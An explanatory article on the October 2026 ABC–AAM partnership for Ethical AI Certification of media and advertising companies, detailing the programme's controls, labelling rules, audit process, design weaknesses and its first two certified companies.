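# The ABC and AAM ethical AI certification for media and advertising companies

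## ABC, AAM and the partnership of October 2026

Ethical AI Certification is a voluntary audit programme for media and advertising companies. An outside auditor examines how a company governs, discloses and supervises its use of artificial intelligence, and a company that passes may show a seal on its website and promotional material. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a not-for-profit auditor in North America, launched the programme in April 2025. On 29 October 2026, AAM partnered with ABC, the United Kingdom's industry-owned media auditor. ABC became known for its newspaper and magazine circulation figures and is unrelated to the American and Australian broadcasters of the same name.

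In *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*, the British auditor ABC UK presents an international partnership to help media and advertising organisations demonstrate responsible AI practices. ABC expects consumers, advertisers and regulators to have more confidence in these organisations' use of AI. Regulators are a recent addition, since the stated aim at the original launch was to build trust with readers and advertisers (Alliance for Audited Media, 2025). A publisher under inquiry might want an outside auditor's report, but ABC's summary names no regulator that has agreed to give the certificate any weight.

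### The terms of the partnership

Most details of how the partnership works are unknown. ABC calls it international, but its headline and summary don't list the countries covered or give a price. It is also unclear which of the two bodies audits companies in Britain and whose seal those companies display.

Before the partnership, AAM's own staff reviewed each company's evidence, and AAM itself issued the seal and published the names of the companies that passed, according to its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide*. On 24 November 2026, nearly four weeks after the announcement, AAM's web page for the programme, *AAM’s Ethical AI Certification*, still did not mention ABC.

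ABC UK's *FAQs* says that other industry organisations generally set the standards for ABC's assurance services, and ABC acts as an approved auditor. Its staff examine the evidence and send a private report to the client and to the organisation responsible for the standard. Either ABC or that organisation then grants the certificate. ABC now lists Ethical AI Certification among these services, so the most likely arrangement is that AAM keeps control of the framework and ABC audits its own clients. Even if this guess is right, it doesn't settle who grants the certificate. An advertiser who doubts a British publisher's seal would need to know which body made the judgement and which one holds the report.

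It is only partly clear who may apply. ABC's wording, "across media and advertising", is broad enough to include publishers, agencies and technology suppliers. AAM wrote its guide almost entirely for publishers, but the first company it certified was Integral Ad Science, which sells ad verification (checks that advertisements reach real people in suitable places). AAM had therefore already opened the programme to companies that are not publishers.

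### Two bureaus of circulation

Both auditors began under almost the same name and for the same reason. Newspapers charge advertisers according to how many copies reach readers, but they count the copies themselves, so an advertiser who cannot check the count may be overcharged.

AAM was founded in 1914 as the Audit Bureau of Circulations. Accounts differ on who led the effort. MediaPost's *Doing Business With An Ethical AI Certified Supply Chain* credits the buyers of advertising space, acting through the Association of National Advertisers and the American Association of Advertising Agencies. Macmillan's *Early Regulation of Advertising* credits publishers, who were responding to advertisers' demands for accurate audience measures and some protection against overcharging. The Macmillan account also gives a political motive. The United States government set up the Federal Trade Commission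 the same year, partly to police advertising abuses, and people in the advertising business urged self-regulation to keep government out.

The AI programme similarly offers companies a certificate they can show as evidence of governance before the law requires it. AAM's *Assurance Outlook*, a report of April 2026, warned publishers that legislation on AI disclosure was starting to emerge and that companies without a formal governance plan risked falling behind.

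ISBA, the trade association of British advertisers, founded the British ABC in 1931. Companies House's *AUDIT BUREAU OF CIRCULATIONS LIMITED* lists its incorporation date as 14 October of that year. Its legal name has not changed, so it still has the name that its American counterpart gave up. ABC is a private company limited by guarantee without share capital, so it has no shareholders to receive dividends.

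Buyers and sellers of advertising own ABC in the sense that they jointly control it. Its permanent board members represent ISBA, the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (for agencies), the News Media Association and the Professional Publishers Association. The Internet Advertising Bureau UK also has a seat. According to ABC UK, committees drawn from both sides of the market write the reporting rules for circulation and other audience data, and ABC's staff have no say over what the rules allow. Members fund ABC through subscriptions and audit fees. ABC says a media owner typically pays less per year than the price of a single page of advertising in one issue.

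AAM is also a membership organisation, whose members include publishers, marketers and agencies. *AAM in Action* (Murphy, 2026), by its chief executive, traces the AI programme to members' questions about how much to disclose and how to write a policy. Both organisations can therefore audit their own paying members, a common arrangement in auditing that has long raised concerns about auditors' independence.

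### Why both now sell assurance

According to ABC UK's *Over 90 years of trust and counting…*, the Daily Express group was the first to join ABC, and 159 more magazines and newspapers followed over the next decade. By 1971, more than 2,000 publications were reporting ABC figures, and together they took an estimated 90% of all press advertising spending. Membership passed 3,500 in 1987. The history gives no membership total for any later year, and there is no reliable current figure for either auditor, so the decline of circulation auditing is hard to quantify.

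Another sign that the business has changed is that British newspaper publishers can now choose to report their circulation privately. The figures then go only to advertising agencies, in a monthly report, and each agency's contact must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Newspapers used to boast about their circulation certificates in public, but some evidently now prefer to keep their figures private.

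Most of the later entries in ABC's history concern other kinds of checking:

- In 1997 ABC issued its first website traffic certificates, 15 of them in the first year.
- In 2006 it carried out what it calls the world's first brand safety audit. Brand safety is the business of keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser.
- In 2010 it began auditing online behavioural advertising, in which companies choose advertisements for a person by tracking what that person does online.
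- In 2016 it carried out its first audit of measures against advertising fraud.
- In 2024 IAB Europe, a digital advertising association, selected it to audit a certification scheme for retail media, the advertising space that shops sell on their own sites.

AAM developed in the same way. By April 2025, according to MediaPost's *AAM Releases 'Ethical' AI Standards*, it had an assurance unit that audited companies for several industry schemes, including those of the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an anti-fraud body for digital advertising. ABC also audits for this group. AAM's assurance staff then helped develop the AI certification.

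The commercial reasons for the certification seem fairly plain. Print advertisers doubted circulation figures. Online, advertisers also had to ask whether visitors were people or programs, and what sort of page their advertisements appeared on. Now they can also wonder whether a person helped make the page. On the podcast The Media Copilot, AAM's chief executive, Richard Murphy, said that publishers, advertisers and audiences are all asking how to tell what is real and who created it. An auditor that already has trained staff and clients who trust it can use both for a new standard at modest cost. AAM's compliance guide openly presents the certificate as a way for publishers to find new revenue, and its *Assurance Outlook* argues that advertisers will be able to distinguish certified publishers from "AI-driven environments".

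The AI certificate gives buyers less information than the older circulation audits do. A circulation audit produces a figure that ABC's auditors can test against distribution records, telephone interviews and site visits, and adjust if the tests do not support it. Buyers can then compare magazines by their figures. Because an audit of AI practices produces only a pass, two publishers with very different practices may hold the same certificate.

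The timing of the audit also differs. For circulation and other audience data, ABC issues the certificate once its system has analysed the publisher's figures and staff have resolved any inaccuracies. The audit comes later, and ABC corrects the certificate if necessary. In ABC's newer assurance work, the audit comes first and the certificate depends on the result, which makes the newer model stricter on this point.

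### Assurance, certification and accreditation

People in the trade use three words for these checks, often loosely. *Assurance* is an independent check that a company's claims or practices meet stated criteria. *Certification* is an outside body's statement that a company has met a standard. *Accreditation* is a higher body's check that the certifier is competent and impartial.

Organic food shows how assurance, certification and accreditation fit together. In assurance, an inspector visits a farm and compares its fields, feed and purchase records with the organic rules. In certification, the inspector's organisation issues a certificate if the farm complies, and the farmer may then put an organic mark on the vegetables. In accreditation, a national body periodically checks whether the inspector's organisation has competent staff and makes impartial decisions. Shoppers who trust the mark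 rely on all of these checks, though they see none of them.

ABC calls it self-certification when a company claims to follow a standard but nobody independent has confirmed it, much as a farmer could simply print "organic" on a box. Many publishers have AI policies on their websites, and these are self-certified unless someone outside the company checks them. An independent check is the clearest thing AAM and ABC add.

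AAM certifies organisations, whereas a programme the Institute for Advertising Ethics created in 2025 certifies individual advertising professionals in the ethical use of AI, according to MediaPost. AAM's certificate covers a company's policies and procedures, not any particular article or advertisement.

AAM developed the framework with its members, audits companies against it and issues the seal. Its compliance guide does not mention an accreditor, meaning a higher body that checks AAM's competence to do this. It is unclear whether an accreditor oversees ABC's AI work.

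Outsiders therefore have to rely on the auditor's word that an audit was done well. The audits may still be good, since ABC's auditors include chartered accountants, certified internal auditors and certified privacy professionals, and poor audits could damage both organisations' reputations.

Accredited AI certification was still taking shape when AAM launched its programme. The British government had promoted certification for some time. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, described assurance techniques and technical standards as critical to responsible adoption of AI, and announced work on a possible assurance profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) included a chapter on the challenges facing a trusted market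 in third-party AI assurance.

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was taking applications until 30 September 2025 from organisations that wanted to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The successful applicants were to help UKAS work out how its existing rules for certifiers should apply to AI. Britain, at least, therefore had no settled system of accreditation for AAM to join in April 2025. This was a weaker excuse for remaining outside accreditation by the time ABC came in, eighteen months later.

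### From launch to partnership

AAM formed working groups of members in 2024 and spent several months building the certification. Kevin Rehberg, its vice president of client development, told MediaPost that there were already general AI guidelines for businesses but none specific to media companies. The resulting framework has eight areas of practice, which AAM calls pillars. AAM launched the certification on 15 April 2025, during the week of the News Industry Mega-Conference in Orlando, Florida.

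Integral Ad Science earned the certification in July 2025. Its chief compliance officer, Kevin Alvero, told MediaNews4U that the company was "paving the way" for responsible AI in advertising. In January 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the main American trade body for digital advertising, published a disclosure framework, and AAM then added elements of it to the certification framework.

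On 22 April 2026, AAM made the certification available to all publishers as part of AAM membership, citing requests from its board and members (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026). MediaPost reported the expansion as a new initiative, although it had covered the launch a year earlier. Readers who see only the later article could easily think the programme began in April 2026.

On 9 September 2026, AAM announced that Editor & Publisher was the first publisher to earn the certification (*Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification*). The partnership with ABC followed seven weeks later.

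ABC and AAM already had ties before the partnership. Both help maintain an industry list of spiders and robots, the automated programs that auditors remove from website traffic before they count human visitors. In January 2024, ABC's chief executive, Simon Redlich, gave AAM his predictions for the year, including some on the impact of AI, according to the news page that carries ABC UK's *In memory of Denise Turner* (2025). Even so, ABC seems to have moved into AI certification quickly, since its website did not list the service in June 2026.

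On 12 November 2026, two weeks after the announcement, ABC began a monthly column on AI governance. ABC UK's *Introducing ‘Ask the AI GP’* presents the columnist, Kathryn Hodgkinson, as ABC's AI governance specialist. According to ABC, Hodgkinson had spent months studying the subject and would now write short, practical articles about it for people in media and advertising. The column is partly marketing for the new service, but it also suggests that ABC has specifically prepared at least one member of staff for AI governance rather than simply handing the work to its circulation auditors.

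### What certification costs

Publishers that belong to AAM get the certification as part of their membership, and AAM's announcement implies that they pay no separate fee. All publisher members therefore help to pay for the programme through their membership, whether or not they apply for certification. A publisher outside AAM would first have to join or come to some other arrangement.

AAM's April 2026 offer covers publishers, so an advertising agency or a technology company such as Integral Ad Science presumably pays a different price. There is no published price for these other companies. Neither AAM's compliance guide nor its certification web page lists a fee or a fixed timetable.

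The price of AI certification in Britain is unknown. ABC membership starts at around £227 a year, and audits start at around £346 for a simple website, a fee meant to cover the work involved. If ABC charges for AI certification in the same way, British publishers will pay for each audit, while AAM's publisher members get theirs as part of their subscription. An AI audit would also probably cost much more than £346, since reviewing a whole company's AI practices is likely to take far longer than auditing a simple website.

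The fee may not be the main obstacle. The first publisher passed four and a half months after AAM included the certification in membership, and nearly seventeen months after the launch. Even when membership covers the fee, an applicant has to spend time writing or revising its policies, training its staff, gathering documents and answering the auditor's questions.

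## What the certification requires and how it is audited

AAM publishes its requirements in an appendix to its compliance guide. The appendix breaks the eight pillars into 13 controls and lists the evidence AAM's auditors review for each one.

AAM expressly marks only two controls as recommendations. The others seem compulsory, though two of them apply only to some companies. AAM seldom uses the word "must" and writes most controls as statements, such as "Organizations have policies for AI usage", but in its certification letter it states that the publisher has met all requirements. AAM describes the documents it lists as recommended, so a company could presumably use other evidence to show that it meets a control.

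These are the controls in AAM's guide, in order:

| Pillar | Control | Evidence AAM reviews | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Policies on AI use | The policies | Required |
| | Yearly review of the policies | Review procedures and their timing | Required |
| Transparency and disclosure | General disclosure of generative AI use | The disclosure and public access to it | Required |
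| | Labels on particular content | The labels and a sample of AI content | Required |
| | Format of the labels | The labels and a sample of AI content | Recommended |
| | Provenance metadata | Presence of metadata, and its validity if present | Recommended |
| Rights and permissions | Right to use material from AI tools | Licensing agreements | Required |
| Accountability and human oversight | Human oversight of AI processes | Teams, processes, controls and tools | Required |
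| | An AI Disclosure Lead | Identity, job description, place in the organisation chart | Required |
| Bias and fairness | Measures against bias | Whether the company trains or modifies models and, if so, has bias controls | Required of companies that build, train or modify models |
| Privacy and data protection | Protection of consumer data | Whether AI has access to consumer data and, if so, the privacy controls | Required where AI has access to consumer data |
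| Training and education | Staff training | Training programmes and their delivery over the year | Required |
| Risk management and adaptation | A risk management process for AI | The process and its application over the year | Required |

### What the pillars ask of a company

A company's AI policies should specify acceptable and prohibited uses, the tools staff may use and who is responsible for oversight. They cover every department and subsidiary that uses AI for content, advertising or dealings with consumers. AAM leaves the substance of the policies to the company. A newspaper that bans AI-written articles and one that publishes them every day could both meet these controls, as long as each has a policy and reviews it once a year.

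The general disclosure explains in plain language how the company uses generative AI for text, images, video, audio and simulated people. It must be open to everyone, so a publisher cannot put it behind a paywall. In its *Assurance Outlook*, AAM also tells companies to publish their full policies, as American City Business Journals does. No control in the guide requires this, so a certified company can apparently publish a short summary and keep the full policy private.

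AAM's two documents differ on rights and permissions. The control in the guide concerns the right to publish what an AI tool produces, while the *Assurance Outlook* refers to rights to the information "powering" the tool, which sounds like the material its developer used to train it. A newspaper that subscribes to a commercial chatbot could realistically meet the guide's version by showing the supplier's terms of use, but it could hardly show licences for the training data.

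AAM wants human oversight of research, production, review and publication, under people senior enough to enforce the rules. Garbati (2026), AAM's vice president of media operations, wrote in *Ethical AI in Action Webinar* that keeping a human in the loop ensures review of AI output before publication, but the control does not expressly require a person to read every item. AAM's labelling rules also cover text that AI has written with little human oversight, so AAM evidently expects some certified publishers to run such text. It is unclear how much oversight a publisher needs to pass this pillar.

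The AI Disclosure Lead, who may work in editorial, marketing, brand safety or compliance, answers colleagues' questions about policy and labelling and trains the people who create, produce and distribute content. AAM also expects all staff to receive general training on policy and risks, and anyone who develops, deploys or monitors AI systems to receive deeper training.

AAM lists its risk management requirements under the heading "Govern, Map, Measure, Manage", the four functions in the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. The company must know which laws apply to its use of AI, assign responsibilities, schedule regular reviews and plan for failures in outside systems that it considers high-risk. AAM says its framework also follows ISO guidelines, but does not cite a particular standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

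### Which content needs a label

A certified company has to put a notice in or beside content when its use of AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. AAM lists six kinds of content that need one:

- *Synthetic copy* is text generated entirely through AI prompts, "with limited human refinement or editorial oversight".
- *Synthetic images* come from text or image prompts. They need a label even if a person edits them afterwards, unless they are obviously unrealistic.
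- *Synthetic video* comes from text, image or video prompts. The same rule applies, with an exemption for obviously stylised or fantastical footage.
- *Synthetic voices* make a real person, living or dead, appear to speak words that the person never spoke. Permission does not remove the need for a label.
- *Digital twins* are AI replicas of real people. They need a label in any role, again even with permission.
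- *AI chatbots in advertisements* need a label when they deal with consumers in ways that simulate human interaction.

Research, editing and post-production are exempt from disclosure, as are technical improvements that don't change the meaning of the content. A reporter can use AI to search court records, and a sound engineer can use it to remove hiss from a recording, without telling the audience.

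The list's relation to the general test is not entirely clear. The appendix seems to treat the six kinds as separate rules, so a realistic AI image would need a label even if it deceived no one. Earlier in the guide, AAM gives a shorter list as examples of misleading content and says there may be other cases. If the listed kinds are only examples, a publisher could argue that a harmless image needs no label, and AAM could require labels for things it has not listed. The appendix is probably the better guide to what auditors do, because it also sets out the evidence they use.

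AAM requires the label but only recommends its format. It advises companies to use the term "AI-generated" in readable type, and to keep the label visible throughout or show it on the first frame or screen. It also advises that spoken labels be clear and at normal speed. A publisher that put a tiny notice under a photograph would not be following this advice, but would not clearly be breaking a requirement.

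### What AAM took from the IAB

*Eight pillars of ethical AI* (Murphy, 2025) recommended the pillars to publishers in November 2025, two months before the IAB released its AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework (IAB, 2026). AAM marks all four of its own transparency controls as aligned with the IAB's framework. It took the reasonable-consumer test, the definitions of synthetic images and video, the chatbot rule and most of the advice on label format from the framework, often word for word. The framework also includes an AI Disclosure Lead, who the IAB says should not become an "approval bottleneck".

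The IAB calls its test materiality. A use of AI is material if it could give a reasonable consumer a false idea of what is real or true in an advertisement, or of which parts a person made. The amount of AI involved is irrelevant. Under the August 2026 version of the framework, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertiser considers three things:

- whether a reasonable consumer could be wrong about the nature or origin of the content;
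- whether AI affects the presentation of the product, claims about its performance or signs of its popularity, in ways that influence purchases;
- whether the content falls outside what consumers expect from ordinary advertising production.

Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) gives an easy case: dragons flying over a city, which no reasonable consumer would mistake for a real event. The IAB's examples are less clear-cut. A furniture retailer needs a label if it uses AI to generate pictures of its products in furnished rooms without photographing either. A supplement company does not need one if it photographs a real bottle and uses AI to place it in a kitchen or gym. A hotel that removes tourists from footage of its property does not need one either, because the IAB regards this as standard editing, although the footage might mislead guests about how crowded the property is.

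Caroline Giegerich, who led the IAB's working group, told AdExchanger that one document could not list every use of AI. She called the line between acceptable enhancement and deception the "core tension" in writing such standards.

The test fits journalism less well than advertising, and the IAB expressly leaves editorial journalism out of its framework. People know that advertisers stage their pictures, but they expect a news photograph to show what happened. The effect on purchases is also a poor measure of harm from a misleading news report. AAM has nevertheless applied the test to news, while making its own rules stricter than the IAB's in several places:

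| Case | AAM | IAB, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text written entirely by AI, with little human oversight | Label | Generally no label |
| Living person's cloned voice reading an advertising script, with permission | Label | No label |
| Living person's digital twin endorsing a product, with permission | Label | No label |
| Editorial journalism | Covered | Outside the framework |

The rule on text is the most important of these additions. The IAB doesn't need one because advertisers are liable for false claims whoever wrote them. Newspaper readers may also want to know whether a journalist wrote the article, and AAM's rule gives them at least some of that information.

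AAM treats all metadata as optional, whereas the IAB wants advertisers to record their labelling decisions in a file's metadata.

AAM's guide still cites the January framework, although the IAB replaced it on 18 August 2026. The differences seem small for AAM's purposes. In January the IAB preferred text labels and allowed icons mainly where text would spoil the advertisement, but since August it has accepted either a text label or a sparkle icon. It also chose "AI-powered" as the wording for chatbots, while AAM recommends "AI-generated" for text labels in general.

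### Provenance metadata

AAM recommends machine-readable metadata that records where a file came from. Its example is C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

With C2PA, a camera or AI image generator attaches to each file a record of the tool used and usually the time. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Editing programs that support the standard can record later changes and sign the record again. Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature and whether the fingerprint still matches the file. The check fails if someone has altered the file without updating the record.

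A valid record helps establish a file's origin and editing history, but it does not prove that the picture is truthful. The IAB acknowledges that few companies use C2PA so far and that people have found ways round it. Missing metadata proves very little, because files can lose it when someone re-saves, compresses or screenshots them, as PPC Land reports from the August framework.

AAM recommends embedding metadata in every AI-created asset, including those that need no visible label. AAM says this lets agencies, publishers, platforms and auditors verify AI use without relying on labels. During the audit, AAM checks whether the company embeds the metadata and, where applicable, tests it with independent tools. A company that embeds none receives a recommendation but can still pass.

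### An invented newspaper

The Harbour Gazette is a fictional regional newspaper that wants the certificate. It uses AI in six ways, and AAM's rules are clearer about some than others.

Reporters use AI to turn recorded interviews into text. This is research, so it needs no label, even if the transcript is inaccurate. If the software drops the word "not" from a councillor's answer and the reporter prints the result, the Gazette has published a serious error but has not broken a labelling rule.

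**Edited summaries.** AI drafts three-line summaries of articles, and an editor checks and corrects each one. These probably need no label, because synthetic copy has only "limited" human refinement or oversight and these summaries get more than that. But AAM does not define "limited". If the editor reads a summary carefully and approves it unchanged, the text is entirely AI-generated but has had proper oversight. Under the appendix it seems exempt, much as European Union law exempts AI text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The body of the guide mentions only "100% synthetic copy", which might well include this summary, so a cautious publisher would label it.

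**Unedited sports reports.** The Gazette uses AI to turn amateur football results into short reports, which go online without an editor seeing them. These reports need a label because they are the clearest case of synthetic copy. The label may not be enough, because the Gazette also has to show human oversight of its publishing. It could argue that an editor monitors the system and looks at some reports after publication, but AAM would have to decide whether that is sufficient.

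The Gazette has no photograph of a proposed bridge, so its designer uses AI to generate a photorealistic picture and adjusts the colours by hand. The picture needs a label despite the manual adjustments, though a cartoon of the bridge would not. The rules are less clear if the designer instead uses AI to fill in part of the sky in a real photograph of the riverbank. AAM could call this image-to-image generation, which needs a label, or a technical improvement that leaves the meaning unchanged. The IAB exempts some background changes in advertisements, but the background of a news photograph may be part of the news.

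**A columnist's cloned voice.** With the columnist's permission, the Gazette uses a synthetic copy of the columnist's voice to read each column aloud. The columnist wrote the words but never spoke them. AAM's definition requires a label even with the columnist's permission. The general test seems to require one too, since listeners would naturally assume that the columnist had recorded the column. The appendix would probably not require a label for a generic computer voice, because it would not belong to a real person. However, AAM's *Assurance Outlook* lists "AI-generated voice content" without limiting it to real people's voices.

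**An advertising chatbot.** A car dealer's advertisement on the Gazette's website includes a chatbot called Sam, which talks with readers about prices and test drives. Sam needs a label if it simulates a human salesperson, but it is less clear who must provide one. The IAB's framework makes the organisation that created the advertisement responsible and only encourages publishers to flag missing labels. AAM expects "organizations" to provide labels and does not distinguish between advertisements the Gazette makes and those it receives. An auditor could therefore hold the Gazette responsible if the dealer omits the label, or could leave the advertisement out of the audit.

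The appendix covers only chatbots in advertisements, not ones that answer readers' questions about the news. The Gazette would have to mention a news chatbot in its general disclosure, but whether the chatbot also needs its own label depends on the general test. MarTech's *IAB updates standard for disclosing AI in ads* reports that, under the August version of the IAB's standard, a chatbot should identify itself as AI when consumers could reasonably mistake it for a human representative. That would be a sensible rule for news chatbots as well.

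### From launch meeting to annual review

If the Gazette applied, AAM would begin with a launch meeting to explain the framework and go over the checklist. According to its web page for the programme, AAM also uses this stage to settle the scope of the review and the documents it needs. For the Gazette, AAM would have to decide whether to include the dealer's chatbot in the review.

The newspaper would then complete the checklist and send it to AAM with supporting documents such as policies, licences and training records. AAM also interviews the company's experts and watches demonstrations of its processes. In its audit of Editor & Publisher, for example, AAM (2026) looked at how staff applied the policies in daily work.

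AAM next compares the material with the controls and lists any gaps. If it found that the Gazette's football reports had no labels, it would tell the newspaper and advise it on how to fix the problem. The Gazette would have "a reasonable amount of time" to do so, with no fixed deadline. AAM issues the certificate once it can give an unqualified opinion, meaning a conclusion without reservations.

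This process is forgiving, and probably useful for a small publisher with no AI specialist. But AAM may end up judging its own advice, which accountants call a self-review threat. An auditor who has recommended a labelling procedure has some reason to judge it favourably afterwards, and the guide does not require the adviser and the final reviewer to be different people.

AAM reviews certified companies every year. For training and risk management, it examines what the company did throughout the year, so a policy written the week before the audit should not be enough. AAM does not explain in the guide whether the annual review repeats the full audit. The guide also contains no procedure for withdrawing the certificate and no requirement to tell AAM about a major new AI system between reviews. The Gazette could pass in March, start publishing AI-written court reports in April and keep its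 seal until the next year's review.

### What is public and what is private

Anyone can read AAM's framework, the company's general disclosure and the labels on its content, and can look up certified companies on AAM's Assurance List.

A company that passes receives a certification report, which it can share with advertisers and other interested parties, and a management report, which describes AAM's work and findings in detail, along with any recommendations. The guide doesn't require the company to publish either report, so a reader of the Gazette might never learn that AAM had found a problem with the football reports.

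AAM also does not disclose who has failed, stating in its guide that "only companies that pass certification are identified." It publishes no figures for applications, failures or withdrawals, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. A publisher without the seal may never have applied, may still be working through AAM's list of gaps or may have given up. AAM gives no reason for this policy, but it describes certification as a collaborative process, and publishers would presumably be slower to volunteer if they risked a public failure.

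### Weak points in the design

AAM examines a sample of AI-generated content but publishes no sample size, and it is unclear who chooses the items. Suppose a large publisher forgets to label 5% of its AI-generated items. An auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. To reduce that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to check about 60. It is reasonable to leave auditors some discretion, because one number might not suit both a trade magazine and a national newspaper group. AAM could still state the number in each company's certification report, but the guide includes no commitment to do so.

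The auditor can sample only content that someone has identified as AI-generated. If a reporter pastes a chatbot's text into an article and tells nobody, the article will probably not be in the pool being sampled, however large the sample is. This part of the audit is therefore poorly suited to finding undeclared use, which is arguably what worries readers most. Metadata could help with images and recordings, which is a good argument for making it compulsory, at least for files the company creates itself.

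None of the controls tests whether AI output is accurate, even though the *Assurance Outlook* lists reliability first among its concerns. There AAM warns that AI can produce incorrect or misleading content that is hard to detect without proper oversight, and it advises publishers to decide how staff should review, verify and approve AI output. The guide requires human oversight but sets no maximum error rate or minimum standard of fact-checking. An auditor could confirm that the Gazette has an editor in charge of AI summaries without checking any summary against its article.

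This limit is defensible because AAM's staff can't re-report a newspaper's stories, and few editors would want an outside auditor to rule on disputed facts. But AAM could count corrections to AI-assisted articles, or compare a few summaries with the originals, without making any editorial judgement. For now, advertisers should not treat the seal as evidence that a publisher's AI content is correct.

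The bias control applies only to companies that build, train or modify AI models, so a newspaper that uses a commercial chatbot as supplied is exempt. AAM reasons that measures against bias should be in proportion to a company's control over the model. That is fair for training, since the Gazette cannot retrain someone else's model, but the newspaper can still notice if its image generator nearly always depicts criminals as young men, and it can change its instructions or stop using the tool. AAM recommends this kind of monitoring in its *Assurance Outlook*, but the control does not require it. Even for companies the control covers, AAM reviews only whether bias controls are "present", and the guide contains no test of how well they work.

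AAM's claims about the certificate vary in scope. Garbati describes it as verification that a publisher's policies and processes align with the eight pillars, which closely matches what the audit checks. The *Assurance Outlook* promises audiences "a clear understanding of when and how AI is used", but whether they get it depends on how well each company writes its disclosures and labels its content.

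### ABC's version and technology companies

It is unclear whether ABC audits British companies against exactly the same text. ABC UK does not mention the eight pillars in the summary of its October announcement. Much of AAM's text would work in Britain without changes, since the controls on privacy and risk refer to whatever laws apply to the company. The disclosure rules might need adapting, because they follow the framework of an American trade body. A British publisher considering the certificate should ask ABC for the current list of controls rather than rely on AAM's guide.

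AAM has published no separate controls for technology companies. Integral Ad Science earned its certificate under AAM's Ethical AI Framework, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft, Google, IAS Enforcing AI Ethics*, before AAM added the IAB's rules. AAM describes its guidelines as flexible across business models, so it probably decides early in each audit which controls are relevant. Rules on synthetic articles and columnists' voices matter little to a company that analyses advertisements, but the bias control, which many newspapers can skip, would apply in full if the company trains its own models.

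## The first two certified companies

By early December 2026, AAM had announced two certified companies, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and the trade magazine Editor & Publisher (E&P). IAS sells AI-based products to advertisers, and E&P has used a chatbot to draft articles.

### Integral Ad Science

IAS is an ad verification company. An airline that buys space on thousands of websites cannot check every page in advance, so its ad might appear beside a report of a plane crash or be shown to a program that imitates a human visitor. Pages load too quickly for a person to make these judgements in time, so companies like IAS sell software that tries to detect both problems.

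IAS uses AI in all its products. AAM's *Integral Ad Science Receives Industry’s First Ethical AI Certification* (2025) lists the main uses as prediction, decision-making, protection and targeting. IAS's platform records up to 280 billion interactions a day, or more than three million a second.

AAM audited IAS at two levels. It examined AI policies, risk management and oversight across the company, then looked at individual products to confirm that IAS's methods were valid and that the company had quality controls for its data and models. Kevin Alvero, IAS's chief compliance officer, says in AAM's *Setting the Standard for Responsible AI* (2025) that the auditors also checked whether IAS applied its controls consistently.

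The product-level work is surprising because none of the 13 controls in AAM's current guide explicitly calls for a review of a product's methods. AAM may have added criteria for IAS or treated this work as part of risk management. Either way, IAS seems to have had a more technical audit than a publisher should expect.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this part of the audit because AAM's announcement does not name the products that the auditors examined or explain what made a method valid. Checking that a company has quality controls is also different from measuring how often its software is wrong. Suppose an IAS product wrongly marked 3% of harmless news pages as unsuitable for advertising, costing their publishers revenue. IAS could track that error rate, put someone in charge of it and still pass, since AAM publishes no maximum.

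For advertisers who care mainly about accuracy, a Media Rating Council audit is a better starting point than the ethical AI certification. The council, a non-profit that sets standards for audience measurement, audits and accredits particular IAS products, which IAS lists on its website. Outside criticism is also useful to these advertisers. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology*, for example, describes pages with obscene and violent titles on a site that appeared to run code from IAS and its competitor DoubleVerify.

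### The other AI certificates IAS holds

IAS already had experience with AI audits. In April 2024, Integral Ad Science (2024) announced that it had earned a Responsible AI Certification from TrustArc, a privacy compliance company. TrustArc based its criteria on the European Union's AI Act, the NIST risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, among other sources. By July 2025, IAS also held ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

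This experience may explain why IAS passed AAM's audit only 15 weeks after the programme's launch. It would already have had written policies, a risk process and staff used to answering auditors' questions. A newspaper without these would need much more preparation.

Integral Ad Science's (IAS) web page *Responsible AI* now also lists a registration with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security. IAS calls this a certification, but it is based on the company's own published assessment of its security controls, which in ABC's terms is self-certification.

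When IAS renewed its ISO certificate in February 2026, it widened the scope to include its fraud products and Quality Attention, which estimates how much attention an advertisement receives. IAS was already selling both, but the earlier certificate presumably did not cover them. AAM's seal could have similar gaps, and buyers cannot tell from the seal alone, so they should ask what a certificate covers.

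IAS also emphasizes how rare its combination of certificates is. In July 2025 it said that no other company held both the TrustArc and ISO certificates. Knowles (2025), in *Integral Ad Science earns first AAM ethical AI certification*, reported the next day that IAS was "one of the few" to hold both, which is a noticeably weaker claim. By February 2026 IAS was saying that no other company in the world held those two certificates and AAM's. This is not very impressive, since AAM had not announced any other certified company by then.

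Alvero gave AAM two plausible reasons why IAS wanted another certificate. He said this one was designed for the media industry and offered the kind of transparency that advertisers, agencies and publishers were asking for. He also expected that media companies would eventually have to provide outside assurance, and said IAS preferred to act early. His claim that the certification creates "the highest level of confidence in our products" goes well beyond what AAM has published about the audit, but AAM printed it without qualification.

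In December 2025, five months after the first audit, IAS announced IAS Agent, an AI assistant that makes recommendations to customers. AAM could not have examined the finished product in that audit, but it could have done so in its yearly review, due around July 2026. IAS still listed the certificate in October 2026, which suggests that it passed the review, but neither IAS nor AAM seems to have announced the result or said whether the review included the assistant.

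### Editor & Publisher

E&P has covered the news business since 1901. It publishes a magazine and a website and produces interviews and broadcasts for people who run news organisations.

Its editor-in-chief, Gretchen Peck, led the certification work and is also in charge of the journalism that AAM was reviewing. At IAS, the executive who spoke for the audit was a compliance officer, whose job is to check other departments' work. Peck's dual role is probably unavoidable at a small publisher, but it makes the outside auditor's independence more important.

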